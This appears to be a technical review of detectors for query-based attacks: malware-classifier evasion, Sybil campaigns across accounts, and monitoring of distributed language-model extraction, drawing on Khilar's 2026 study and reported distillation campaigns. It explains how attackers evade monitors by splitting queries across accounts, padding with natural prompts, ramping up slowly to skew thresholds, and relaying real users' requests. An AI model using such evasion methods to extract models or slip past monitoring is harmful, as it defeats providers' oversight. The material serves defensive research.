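The attacks add features from benign programs to malware until the service classifies it as benign or the query budget runs out. They change only feature lists, not real files. After each change, a check restores any feature that the attacker couldn't have altered without breaking the program. This check is approximate. Rashid and Such cite an earlier study in which a little over 60% of inputs made this way ran as expected in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing suspicious programs. So some of the successful evasions, with or without MalProtect, might not have worked as real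 malware.

They also tried three attacks designed for images, including the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, on one of the classifiers. None produced an evasive program, because the check reversed the changes the attacks needed. Their own black-box attack evaded the same classifier more than 80% of the time. Detection rates from image attacks are therefore a poor guide to how a defence would perform on malware.

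### Results against black-box and gray-box attackers

The black-box attacker adds benign features at random. Without a stateful defence, this attack had an average evasion rate of over 70% and reached 100% against some classifiers. Only veto voting limited the evasion rate to about 50%. The rate peaked at about 18% against MalProtect, but exceeded 60% in most cases against earlier stateful defences. MalProtect detected the attacks after about five queries on AndroZoo, seven on SLEIPNIR and two on DREBIN.

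The gray-box attacker has the training data and starts with the features that are most common in benign programs. In its best results, MalProtect lowered the average evasion rate from a peak of 84% to 13% on AndroZoo, from 94% to 5% on SLEIPNIR and from 91% to 6% on DREBIN. With MalProtect, the highest evasion rate for any combination of classifier and dataset was about 20%. It detected attacks after about six queries on AndroZoo and SLEIPNIR, and two on DREBIN.

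The next table compares these figures with the averages for three other defences. The L0 defence, which Rashid and Such built as a stand-in for detectors like Blacklight, raises an alarm when two queries differ in fewer than ten features.

| Dataset | No stateful defence | L0 | PRADA | Stateful Detection | MalProtect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo | 84% | 57.5% | 46.9% | 37.5% | 13% |
| SLEIPNIR | 94% | 43.8% | 19.3% | 50.3% | 5% |
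| DREBIN | 91% | 71.3% | 62.0% | 69.9% | 6% |

The columns are not perfectly comparable, because the first and last show the peak and best results while the others show overall averages. The gap is still large, except against PRADA on SLEIPNIR. PRADA achieved its lower rates partly by flagging much legitimate traffic.

The earlier defences were also at a disadvantage. Stateful Detection ran without its learned encoder, which works only on images. It also needs 50 stored queries, which is a handicap in such short campaigns. The attacks also suit MalProtect's indicators unusually well, because a single step can add anything from a handful of features to nearly all the available ones. If the benign programs supplied 1,000 features, the first query would gain about 500 on average. For the 70-feature program in the worked example, that would raise S3A to 10.4.

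A step that large passes the L0 defence, which looks for differences of fewer than ten features, but indicators 3A, 3B and 4A are designed to catch it. This may explain how MalProtect could detect attacks after two queries. Neither attacker knows that a detector is present, so neither has any reason to be more careful. The evasion rates of 18% and 20% are therefore weak evidence of how well an attacker who knew about the detector would do.

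### The adaptive attacker

Rashid and Such also tested an attacker who knows everything about MalProtect and the classifier. This attacker adds fewer features at a time, which weakens the indicators that count features. It also removes some existing features, which weakens indicator 2 and may lower the autoencoder loss. Rashid and Such could run the attack only on AndroZoo and DREBIN, because SLEIPNIR's features can't be removed without risk to the program. They always used the same classifier, a neural network trained on adversarial examples.

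The attack did not significantly raise the evasion rate against either version of MalProtect with up to 500 queries. In some cases the rate fell as the attacker removed more features. Rashid and Such think this is because the attacker was removing benign features needed to fool the classifier.

That explanation doesn't fit well with the paper's other results. Against the three earlier defences, the same attack succeeded 62% to 73% of the time on average, and the rate stayed steady however many features the attacker removed. So the attack could still fool the classifier, and MalProtect must have stopped most of it by detecting it. This is better evidence for MalProtect than the black-box and gray-box results, because the attacker's steps were less conspicuous.

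It is still a weak test of an attacker with complete knowledge. The attack follows a fixed rule for how much to add and remove, and never uses the decision model's output to choose a change. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) sets a higher standard. It calls an attack oblivious if it tries only to fool the malware classifier, and adaptive if it also requires the detector's score for the modified program to stay below the alarm threshold. If *f* is the classifier, *g* the detector and *τ* its threshold, an adaptive attack has to find a program *x′* that meets both conditions:

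*f*(*x′*) = benign and *g*(*x′*) ≤ *τ*.

By this definition, the attacker in the MalProtect test has the knowledge for an adaptive attack but doesn't pursue that attack's objective. MalProtect withstood some sensible guesses about how to look normal, but the test didn't measure how often an attack aimed directly at both conditions would succeed.

Meeting both conditions would be harder than fooling the classifier alone. The attacker can change only certain features, and the features that make a program look benign to the classifier may also raise the autoencoder loss. Four of the scores also depend on the history, which contains other customers' queries that even a well-informed attacker might not see. But the most influential score depends only on the program and the training data, so an attacker who has the autoencoder and that data could calculate it exactly before sending a query.

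Indicator 2 may also be easier to weaken than its design allows for. Attackers have to preserve malicious behaviour throughout a campaign, but not always the features that reveal it. Rashid and Such themselves note that some features can be removed from Android apps without changing what the apps do. The survey *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* (2025) found that current query attacks only add benign features and leave the malicious ones intact. It suggests that future attacks could alter the malicious features too, which would reduce the number of features that successive queries share.

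### False alarms in ordinary traffic

In Rashid and Such's test with malware prepared offline, MalProtect's accuracy stayed above 90% when attacks made up 10% to 90% of queries. The other queries were split evenly between benign programs and unmodified malware. MalProtect's false positive rate, the share of benign programs labelled malware, stayed close to that of the classifier alone.

Accuracy is misleading when a large share of the queries is adversarial. If 90% of the queries are adversarial and 5% are unmodified malware, a service that answered "malware" to everything would be right 95% of the time. With a 10% adversarial share, it would be right only 55% of the time. Rashid and Such recognise this problem in PRADA's results. They cite MalProtect's low false positive rate and another measure of how well it separates the two classes as evidence that it does something more useful than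 answer "malware" to everything.

The false positive rate is therefore the more important result, but the test was too small to measure it precisely. Each setting had a little over 1,000 queries, of which about 450 were benign at the 10% share and only about 50 at the 90% share. Even if MalProtect had flagged none of the 450, the true rate could have been as high as 0.7%. On a service with a million benign queries a day, that rate would produce up to 7,000 false positives daily.

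The published false positive rate for MalProtect doesn't count false alarms on malware. If MalProtect mistakes a security company's malware sample for part of a campaign, it answers "malware", which is correct. This does no harm if that answer is the only response. If the operator also used the alarm to ban accounts, the company could lose its account, a risk the published rate doesn't measure.

The benign queries were also easier for MalProtect to handle than real traffic would be. Rashid and Such drew unique programs at random, so the test contained no repeated files. On a real service, two customers might scan the same popular app within minutes. Since MalProtect keeps one history for everyone, the second scan would have a distance of zero and the highest score on indicator 1. The developer in the worked example would cause a similar problem with each new version of an app. The low influence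 of the similarity indicators may prevent many of these false alarms, but the test can't confirm this.

Changes in software over time are another likely source of errors. An autoencoder trained on old apps may reproduce new ones badly, which would raise the score that most influences the decision. Rashid and Such expect operators to re-evaluate the indicators and the decision model regularly, and suggest pairing MalProtect with a system that detects when the data have changed enough to require re-evaluation.

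### Later work

No independent replication of MalProtect seems to have appeared by October 2026, nor any published attack designed to break it. *EGAMA-RC* (2026), which presents a system for analysing malware in computer memory, cites MalProtect as an example of the rigour that researchers now expect in this area, but does not rerun it. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models*, tailored attacks lowered the detection rates of stateful defences for image classifiers, but MalProtect was not among them. All the figures for MalProtect therefore come from its designers' own tests, on programs at least four years old when they published it.

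## Campaigns spread over many accounts

An attacker can keep each account's running totals small by using more accounts, which also defeats indicators that compare one account's queries with each other. For example, Chen and colleagues' Stateful Detection needs 50 stored queries from an account before each alert. An attacker who sends 10,000 closely related queries from one account would set off about 196 alerts. If the attacker splits those queries evenly across 250 accounts, each account sends only 40, so the detector never computes a score.

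If the attacker loses an account with each alert, splitting the queries across accounts hardly changes the number of accounts needed. An account can safely send 50 queries, so 10,000 queries take 200 accounts, compared with the 196 lost to alerts without splitting. But the 200 accounts survive, and the operator never learns that there was a campaign. Once the stored queries expire, the attacker can use the same accounts again.

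Indicators that examine the content of an account's queries weaken more gradually. In the invented example of a campaign hidden among cover queries, 5.8% of the attacker's queries fell near the decision boundary, compared with 2% of ordinary ones, and 1,000 queries were enough to tell the attacker from an ordinary customer. If the attacker split those 1,000 queries evenly over 25 accounts, each account would send 40, of which about 2.3 would fall near the boundary, compared with 0.8 for an ordinary customer. An alarm set at six or more such queries would flag roughly one ordinary account in 7,000, but fewer than 3% of the attacker's accounts. Combining the queries from all 25 accounts would make the campaign as conspicuous as before, but the operator doesn't know which accounts to combine.

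### One history for all users

The most direct remedy is to analyze queries from all accounts together. Blacklight compares each query with those of every user, and MalProtect also keeps a shared history, so splitting near-duplicate queries across accounts doesn't hide their similarity. This mainly helps against evasion, because pooling extraction queries doesn't make them more alike.

A shared history also lets one user learn about another's queries. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) calls this a privacy side channel, meaning that a component around the model reveals more about the training data or users' queries than the model would by itself. An attacker can find out whether somebody has submitted a particular picture by uploading it and seeing whether Blacklight refuses it as a near-duplicate.

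In a test on CIFAR-10, the attack correctly classified all 1,000 pictures that simulated users had sent and all 1,000 that nobody had sent. Blacklight's low false positive rate makes the leak worse, because a refusal almost always means that a similar picture is in the history. The attacker must already have the picture, or one very like it, so this method can confirm a suspicion that someone sent it but can't reveal an unknown picture. Confirming this could still be serious if the picture were a medical scan or a confidential document.

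Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that a defence can't both protect privacy by treating each user separately and resist Sybil attacks. The extraction detectors they surveyed all worked per account, so they were open to such attacks. Extending PRADA to all users, as Blacklight's designers had suggested, would create a similar leak.

The attacker learns from the refusal rather than from the stored history. An operator who only recorded matches for later review would close this channel, but would let an evasion attack continue until somebody read the log.

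### Filters that ignore the account

A filter that checks each query by its content can work without identifying the sender. Atli and colleagues made this argument for their filter in 2019, and Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues tested it directly in *FlowGuard* (2026). They designed FlowGuard for intrusion detection systems in power grids, which classify network traffic as an attack or benign and often return only that label.

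FlowGuard uses a normalizing flow, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data through a continuous, reversible movement. To judge a query *x*, it runs the movement backwards until it reaches a noise point *z*₀. It then calculates the query's log-likelihood, which measures how probable the query is under the learned distribution:

log *p*(*x*) = log *p*₀(*z*₀) − ∫ tr(∂*f*/∂*z*) d*t*.

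*p*₀ is the bell-curve distribution of the noise, and *f* is the velocity of the movement at each point *z*. The first term is high if the query leads back to a typical noise point. The integral from time 0 to 1 corrects for how much the flow stretches or compresses the space around the query. FlowGuard blocks the query if the result falls below a threshold.

Schwarzer and colleagues tested FlowGuard on CIFAR-10 images, not network traffic. They used two extraction attacks, MAZE and DisGUIDE, which generate images without any real data. Each attack sent 200 queries from either one client or 100 clients, and the test also included 200 ordinary images.

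| Detector | MAZE, one client | MAZE, 100 clients | DisGUIDE, one client | DisGUIDE, 100 clients | Ordinary queries wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 84% | 0% | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| FDINet | 54.5% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| FlowGuard | 96.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 100% | 17% |

PRADA was bound to fall to zero, because spreading 200 queries over 100 clients left each client with two, and PRADA needs about 100 distances for its test. FlowGuard's steady results were equally predictable, since it ignores which account sent a query. The experiment therefore shows more about how well FlowGuard recognises invented pictures than about distributed attackers in general.

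A false positive rate of 17% is far too high for most services. The hypothetical service with a million ordinary queries a day would wrongly block 170,000 of them. If a campaign sent 500 queries, only about one alert in 350 would be real. A different threshold might help a great deal against DisGUIDE, because nearly all of its queries had lower likelihoods than the ordinary ones. It might help less against MAZE, whose queries overlapped more with ordinary traffic. Schwarzer and colleagues ran each condition once and tested no attacker who tried to raise the likelihood of the queries. They also limit their claims to attackers without real data. FlowGuard would probably assign higher likelihoods to queries from attackers who have relevant pictures.

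### Testing whether accounts work together

A third approach keeps accounts separate but looks for links between them. Kesarwani and colleagues did this for decision trees by searching for the group of users who together had learned the most about the model. *FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to neural networks, assuming that accounts running the same attack send queries that differ from the training data in the same way.

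They measure this difference with a feature distortion index. For each class, the operator picks *K* training pictures that the classifier labels with high confidence, called anchors. When a query *x* receives label *c*, the detector compares the network's internal response to it with its response to each anchor *x*ⱼ in that class, at several layers:

*I*(layer *l*, anchor *j*) = ‖*F*ˡ(*x*) − *F*ˡ(*x*ⱼ)‖,

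where *F*ˡ is the output of layer *l*. With the CIFAR-10 settings of 100 anchors and five layers, each query gets 500 distances. A small network classifies these as ordinary or suspicious, and the detector averages its verdicts over a batch from one account.

To check two accounts for collusion, Yao and colleagues compare their average distortion with a two-sample *t*-test:

*t* = (mean₁ − mean₂) / (*s* √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)),

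where *s* is the pooled standard deviation and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of observations. If a difference this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, the test treats the accounts as unrelated. Otherwise, it treats them as colluding.

This rule has a serious flaw. It treats failure to find a difference as evidence that there is none, so it is more likely to link unrelated accounts when they have sent few queries. Suppose two unrelated accounts differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 50,000 queries each, *t* is 15.8 and the test correctly separates them. With 40 queries each, *t* is 0.45, a difference that chance would produce about two-thirds of the time, and the test wrongly links them.

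The experiment avoided the problem by giving 100 clients 50,000 queries each, with between two and 20 of the clients colluding. In the paper's other tests, 50,000 queries was the budget for a complete extraction campaign, so the experiment shows whether the method can link several full-sized campaigns, but not whether it can link the small pieces of a single campaign.

Yao and colleagues report identifying colluders with over 91% accuracy. The formula for this figure appears to count only pairs of colluding accounts, so it wouldn't measure how many innocent pairs the test links. If it counted all 4,950 pairs among the 100 clients, the result would be unimpressive. Even with 20 colluders, only 190 of those pairs would be colluding, so a detector that never reported collusion would be 96% accurate.

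The test also couldn't reliably distinguish Knockoff Nets from another attack that used the same public image collection. Two independent attackers, or two honest customers, could therefore look like one party if they worked with the same dataset.

An attacker can evade the single-account part of FDINET by adding ordinary queries, but Yao and colleagues found that this multiplied the total number of queries by 2.5 to 5.8. Altering the queries to resemble training data worked better in some cases. On CIFAR-10, it reduced detection of Knockoff Nets from 80% to between 32% and 51%.

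### The benign-coordination barrier

All these methods have to allow for honest users who resemble each other, which is the central problem in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026). This October preprint is the most thorough test of distributed extraction among the studies here. However, it covers the extraction of language models, using chat logs, so its detection rates don't apply directly to image or malware classifiers. It also doesn't cover evasion.

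Khilar assumes that the operator can't link accounts through payment or network data and sees only their queries. Each week, a monitor searches for the group of accounts that stands out most. It will always find some group, because honest users also coordinate. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework, and a company's scripts may send similar requests from several accounts. The monitor can detect a campaign only if it stands out more than the most distinctive honest group.

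Khilar calls this limit the benign-coordination barrier. If *ψ*(*G*) is the score of a group *G* and *α* the acceptable false positive rate, the barrier is the smallest threshold *τ* for which

P(highest *ψ*(*G*) among honest groups ≤ *τ*) ≥ 1 − *α*.

Suppose the highest-scoring honest group stays at or below 3.0 in 99 weeks out of 100. A detector set to a 1% false positive rate then misses a campaign that scores 2.8, even if a typical honest group scores only 0.5.

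Any test that catches a campaign also flags an honest group that behaves exactly like it. If such a group appears in a share *π* of ordinary weeks and the operator accepts false alarms in a share *α* of them, the detection rate can be at most *α*/*π*. For example, if *π* is 20% and *α* is 1%, no test can catch more than 5% of campaigns.

A campaign that differs even slightly from honest traffic becomes detectable eventually. If *D* measures how much evidence an average week provides, the best test needs about

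ln(1/*α*) / *D* weeks.

For a false positive rate of 1%, that is 4.6 weeks when *D* is 1 and 18 weeks when *D* is 0.25. Disguising the campaign therefore gives the attacker more time, but this calculation assumes that the weeks are independent and that honest traffic doesn't change.

### How the group detector works

Khilar's detector first converts every query into an embedding and summarises each account's embeddings in a fingerprint of its topics. It then compares this fingerprint with ordinary traffic from the previous four weeks, so that a popular topic doesn't look suspicious just because many people ask about it. The comparison produces a list of numbers showing how the account deviates from normal.

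The next step is to find accounts that deviate in the same direction. Each row of a matrix *Y* describes one account, so *YY*ᵀ contains the similarity between every pair of accounts. The leading eigenvector of *YY*ᵀ describes their strongest shared pattern and gives each account a weight. The detector selects the smallest set of accounts that together carry half the total weight.

Finally, it scores the selected group by comparing how concentrated its queries are at two scales:

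score = log *S*(coarse) − log *S*(fine).

*S* is 1 for independent ordinary queries and higher for concentrated ones. A group that asks many different maths questions might have a coarse value of 20 and a fine value of 1.5, which gives a score of 2.6. A company that sends nearly identical requests might have values of 20 and 15, which gives 0.3. Khilar designed the score around this contrast, but the tests didn't support the idea that it explains why the detector works, since repeating prompts exactly reduced detection only from 79% to 73%. The detector seems to respond more generally to groups whose topics are rare in ordinary traffic.

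#### Why padding fails against one version

An attacker can use natural prompts as cover queries, which Khilar calls padding. A small invented example shows why this works and how to counter it. Three attacking accounts each deviate by 4 towards mathematics, and one honest chemistry student deviates by 5 in another direction. The strength of a shared pattern is the sum of the squared deviations, which is 3 × 4² = 48 for the attackers and 5² = 25 for the student, so the detector selects the attackers.

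If half of each attacker's queries are natural, the deviations shrink to 2 and the attackers' total falls to 12. The detector then selects the student, who isn't coordinating with anyone.

Khilar's remedy, called hollowing, removes each account's similarity to itself and scales all deviations to the same length. The three attackers' deviations still point in the same direction, so their pattern has a strength of 2 with or without padding. The student's deviation matches no other account's, so its strength is zero. Hollowing finds accounts that deviate in the same direction, however small their deviations are.

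### The development and untouched weeks

Khilar used WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each anonymised internet address as an account. The first part of the log contained about a million user messages over 56 weeks, and Khilar tested designs on the last 24 of those weeks. Many design choices depended on those results, so Khilar then froze the detectors and ran them once on 17 later weeks not used in the design. Khilar used the 31 weeks before those 17 only to set thresholds.

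Each simulated campaign used 50 accounts, called colluders, which together sent about 1,640 queries a week, or about 33 per account, to match the volume of ordinary users. The main campaign sent questions from MetaMathQA, a generated set of maths problems.

Setting the threshold was difficult. When Khilar set it once on early weeks, aiming for a 1% false positive rate, the detector flagged 12% of later windows that contained no campaign. Shuffling queries or accounts to simulate ordinary traffic also failed, because it destroyed the coordination among honest accounts that the threshold has to allow for. Setting the threshold using whole past weeks, each compared with the traffic just before it, worked much better.

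These results cover the untouched weeks and use the main embedding method. "Several groups" is a version of hollowing that checks up to 20 groups instead of one.

| Traffic | Plain matrix | Hollowed matrix | Several groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, wrongly flagged | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Maths questions from a dataset | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same, half natural prompts | 0% | 57% | 0% |
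| Real prompts, with extra maths ones | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Random real prompts | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Monitors that examined one account at a time caught at most 1% of campaigns in the development weeks. The MMD test caught 60% of the maths campaigns in those weeks, but its false positive rate was 11.6% instead of the intended 1%.

Hollowing was the only method that caught padded campaigns with nearly the intended false positive rate in every setting. Its detection rate was 50% to 57% across repeated runs with the main embedding. It rose to 89% with a second embedding and to 96% when the detector examined each week's whole population. The second embedding is closely related to the main one, so its result isn't fully independent evidence.

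An alarm also identifies only part of the campaign. In the development weeks, at least 94% of the accounts the plain version flagged were colluders, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of all colluders. The flagged accounts give an analyst a reliable place to start, but blocking them alone would leave most of the campaign running.

The false positive rates are uncertain because there were only 17 untouched weeks, two or three of which contained a false alarm. Khilar makes the same point about a development result with no false alarms in 960 windows. Those windows came from only 24 weeks, so the true rate could be as high as 12%.

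### When colluders are rare

Detecting colluders was much easier in these tests than it would be on a large service. Colluders made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each window, whereas 50 colluders among 100,000 accounts would make up only 0.05%.

Khilar found no detector that was both well calibrated and effective when colluders made up 2.5% or less of accounts. Even the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report would be 2.4% of a service with a million accounts.

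To locate the problem, Khilar combined accounts from different weeks into larger populations and set thresholds using the test data itself, which a real operator couldn't do. As the colluder share fell from 20% to 2% and then to 0.5%, the plain version's detection rate fell from 100% to 42% and then to zero. When Khilar gave the detector the correct list of colluders, their score exceeded the threshold every time. The campaign therefore still stood out as a group, and the detector missed it because it selected the wrong accounts.

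Checking several groups solved much of this problem when Khilar set the threshold with the test data. At a 0.5% share, this method caught every campaign without padding and 17% of padded ones. With thresholds that an operator could set, its false positive rate was at best 5%, and it caught at most 10% of padded campaigns in populations of 5,000 to 7,552. Detection might be harder in a real population of that size, because mixing accounts from different weeks removed much of the honest coordination that makes campaigns difficult to detect.

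### Campaigns that grow slowly

An attacker can also weaken the detector by starting small and growing gradually, because the early queries contaminate the traffic the operator uses to set the threshold. The MMD test has the same weakness.

In the untouched weeks, Khilar tested a campaign that grew steadily for eight weeks before reaching full volume. The hollowed version's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%, the several-groups version's from 89% to 0%, and the plain version's from 80% to 2%.

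Diluting the contamination can require a very long history. A threshold with a 1% false positive rate depends on the highest 1% of past scores, so contaminated weeks determine it once they exceed 1% of the history. If all eight weeks had high scores, the history would have to cover 800 weeks, or about 15 years, to keep them at 1%.

Khilar recommends keeping an old, frozen reference alongside the current one. In the development weeks, a frozen reference raised detection of a slow campaign from 12% to 44%, but had a false positive rate of 5.2%. This approach can't fully solve the problem because ordinary traffic changes too.

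### What stealth costs the attacker

Half the queries in a padded campaign are natural prompts, which may not help train the copy. To measure this loss, Khilar trained a small language model on the prompts and answers that each campaign would collect, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Before this training, the model solved 3.5% of the problems.

After 3,000 maths queries, the score rose by 10.4 percentage points. When half the prompts were natural, it rose by 7.6 points. The least detectable campaign used only real prompts and increased the share of them about maths to half. It evaded every detector but raised the score by only 2.2 points.

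In theory, an attacker can add very few useful queries before an ideal monitor notices. If a share *p* of honest queries is useful and the attacker sends *n* queries, the number of extra useful ones is limited to about

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) *n* ln(1/*α*)).

With *p* at its measured 1.48%, a false positive rate of 1% and 1,640 queries a week for 12 weeks, the attacker can add about 51 useful queries to the 291 that ordinary traffic would contain. This limit assumes that the monitor is given a list of the accounts to watch. Khilar's actual detectors have no such list, so a campaign with half its prompts about maths could evade them.

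Attackers could also write useful prompts in the style of ordinary users. Khilar had a language model rewrite 5,000 maths problems this way, but only 7.9% passed as real user prompts in an automatic check. A campaign based on the most natural rewrites evaded every detector and raised the score by 4.4 points, which no other undetected campaign exceeded. This was 42% of the gain from the undisguised campaign.

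The 42% limit is specific to a weak student model and one skill. A different model that already had some mathematical ability gained 9.8 points from 100 maths prompts, and 900 prompts produced no further gain. Padding did not measurably reduce its improvement. The main experiment also used answers from datasets and logs instead of a live model. The stealthy campaigns gained at most 18 problems out of 400. A better language model might write more convincing prompts.

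An attacker can benefit even from a campaign that is detected quickly. The undisguised campaign usually triggered its first alarm in the first week, but by then the student had gained 8.8 points.

### Honest customers who run tests

The monitor can't distinguish extraction from a customer's evaluation of the model. When Khilar simulated honest groups sending the GSM8K questions from several accounts, the detectors often flagged them. In the untouched weeks, hollowing flagged 100% of the tests from ten accounts and 34% of those from three. The plain version flagged 87% and 88%, respectively.

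The false positive rate of about 2% doesn't include these groups, because it comes from recorded traffic without added tests. An operator with many business customers could see far more false alarms. Broader evaluations caused fewer false alarms. In the development weeks, the plain version flagged only 2% to 7% of tests using MMLU, a collection of questions on many subjects.

Khilar therefore recommends human review before any penalty. A reviewer might recognise a known customer or a standard benchmark, but an attacker could also claim to be running an evaluation.

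### Campaigns documented in 2026

Providers usually have more information than Khilar's monitor uses, such as IP addresses, payment details and shared infrastructure. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extraction from Claude. Miller (2026), in *Anthropic Identifies Illicit Campaigns Targeting Its AI Models*, lists IP address correlations, other metadata and infrastructure indicators among the evidence, and says industry partners helped support the findings. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

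Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic attributed extraction attacks to seven laboratories based in China and linked the largest to operators connected with Alibaba. Khilar cites the September report for the figures on the largest campaign and one relay, a service that forwards requests from its own customers:

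| Campaign | Total exchanges | Accounts | Average per account | Linking evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, three laboratories combined | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 in total | Internet addresses, metadata, infrastructure |
| September, largest campaign | Over 151 million in three months | Over 3,500 | About 470 a day | One fixed prompt |
| September, relay | Almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | About 6 a day | Not given by Khilar |

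The largest campaign made little use of the protection that many accounts can offer. It sent about 43,000 exchanges per account over the three months, roughly 65 times the February average. Khilar considers such accounts visible from their volume alone, but they might not exceed a simple limit. Even on the busiest day, with nearly three million exchanges, accounts averaged about 860 each, below the 1,000 allowed in the invented example. The fixed prompt linked the accounts more clearly, because unrelated customers would have little reason to use exactly the same one.

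Google's Threat Intelligence Group also reported a campaign in February 2026, which Khilar says involved more than 100,000 prompts. The total alone doesn't show whether the attacker used a few busy accounts or many quiet ones.

These cases can't show how often distributed campaigns escape detection, since providers can report only those they find. Attackers whose accounts shared no prompt, address or payment method would be less likely to appear in such reports. The attributions are also the providers' own claims.

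Metadata and query monitoring work better together. In one of Khilar's tests, the operator already knew 30% of the colluders from other evidence. Searching for accounts with similar deviations then recovered 96% to 100% of the full group, in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts. The test assumed that the operator knew the campaign's size and set thresholds using the test data, so results in practice would probably be worse. But a partial list of attackers makes it possible to choose the right accounts, which the detector failed to do on its own in large populations.

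### Relayed requests from real users

A relay, which passes its customers' questions to the provider's model, is much harder to detect from its queries. It can keep the answers as training data. Because real customers write the questions, the relay doesn't have to invent useful prompts or hide them among natural ones.

The relay in the table averaged about 56 requests per account over ten days, too few to stand out by volume. Another relay forwarded more than 12 million exchanges in 14 days. Relayed requests need not be near-duplicates, and out-of-distribution scores detect little because the prompts come from ordinary users. The MMD test missed SeqKD for the same reason.

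If relayed traffic follows exactly the same patterns as other customers' traffic, the limit *α*/*π* applies, and any monitor that uses only queries has to flag honest groups along with the relay. But a real relay could leave a detectable pattern, since one account might mix conversations from several people or the relay might forward only the most valuable requests. Khilar didn't simulate relays and calls this the most important experiment still to do.

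The operator can also slow suspicious accounts at random times and check whether their work moves to other accounts. Such movement would fit a September 2026 joint advisory by three US agencies, which Khilar cites as describing campaigns that switch automatically to other means of access. In Khilar's simulations, the test took 12 weeks and caught every ordinary extraction campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged 82% to 98% of honest teams that did the same.
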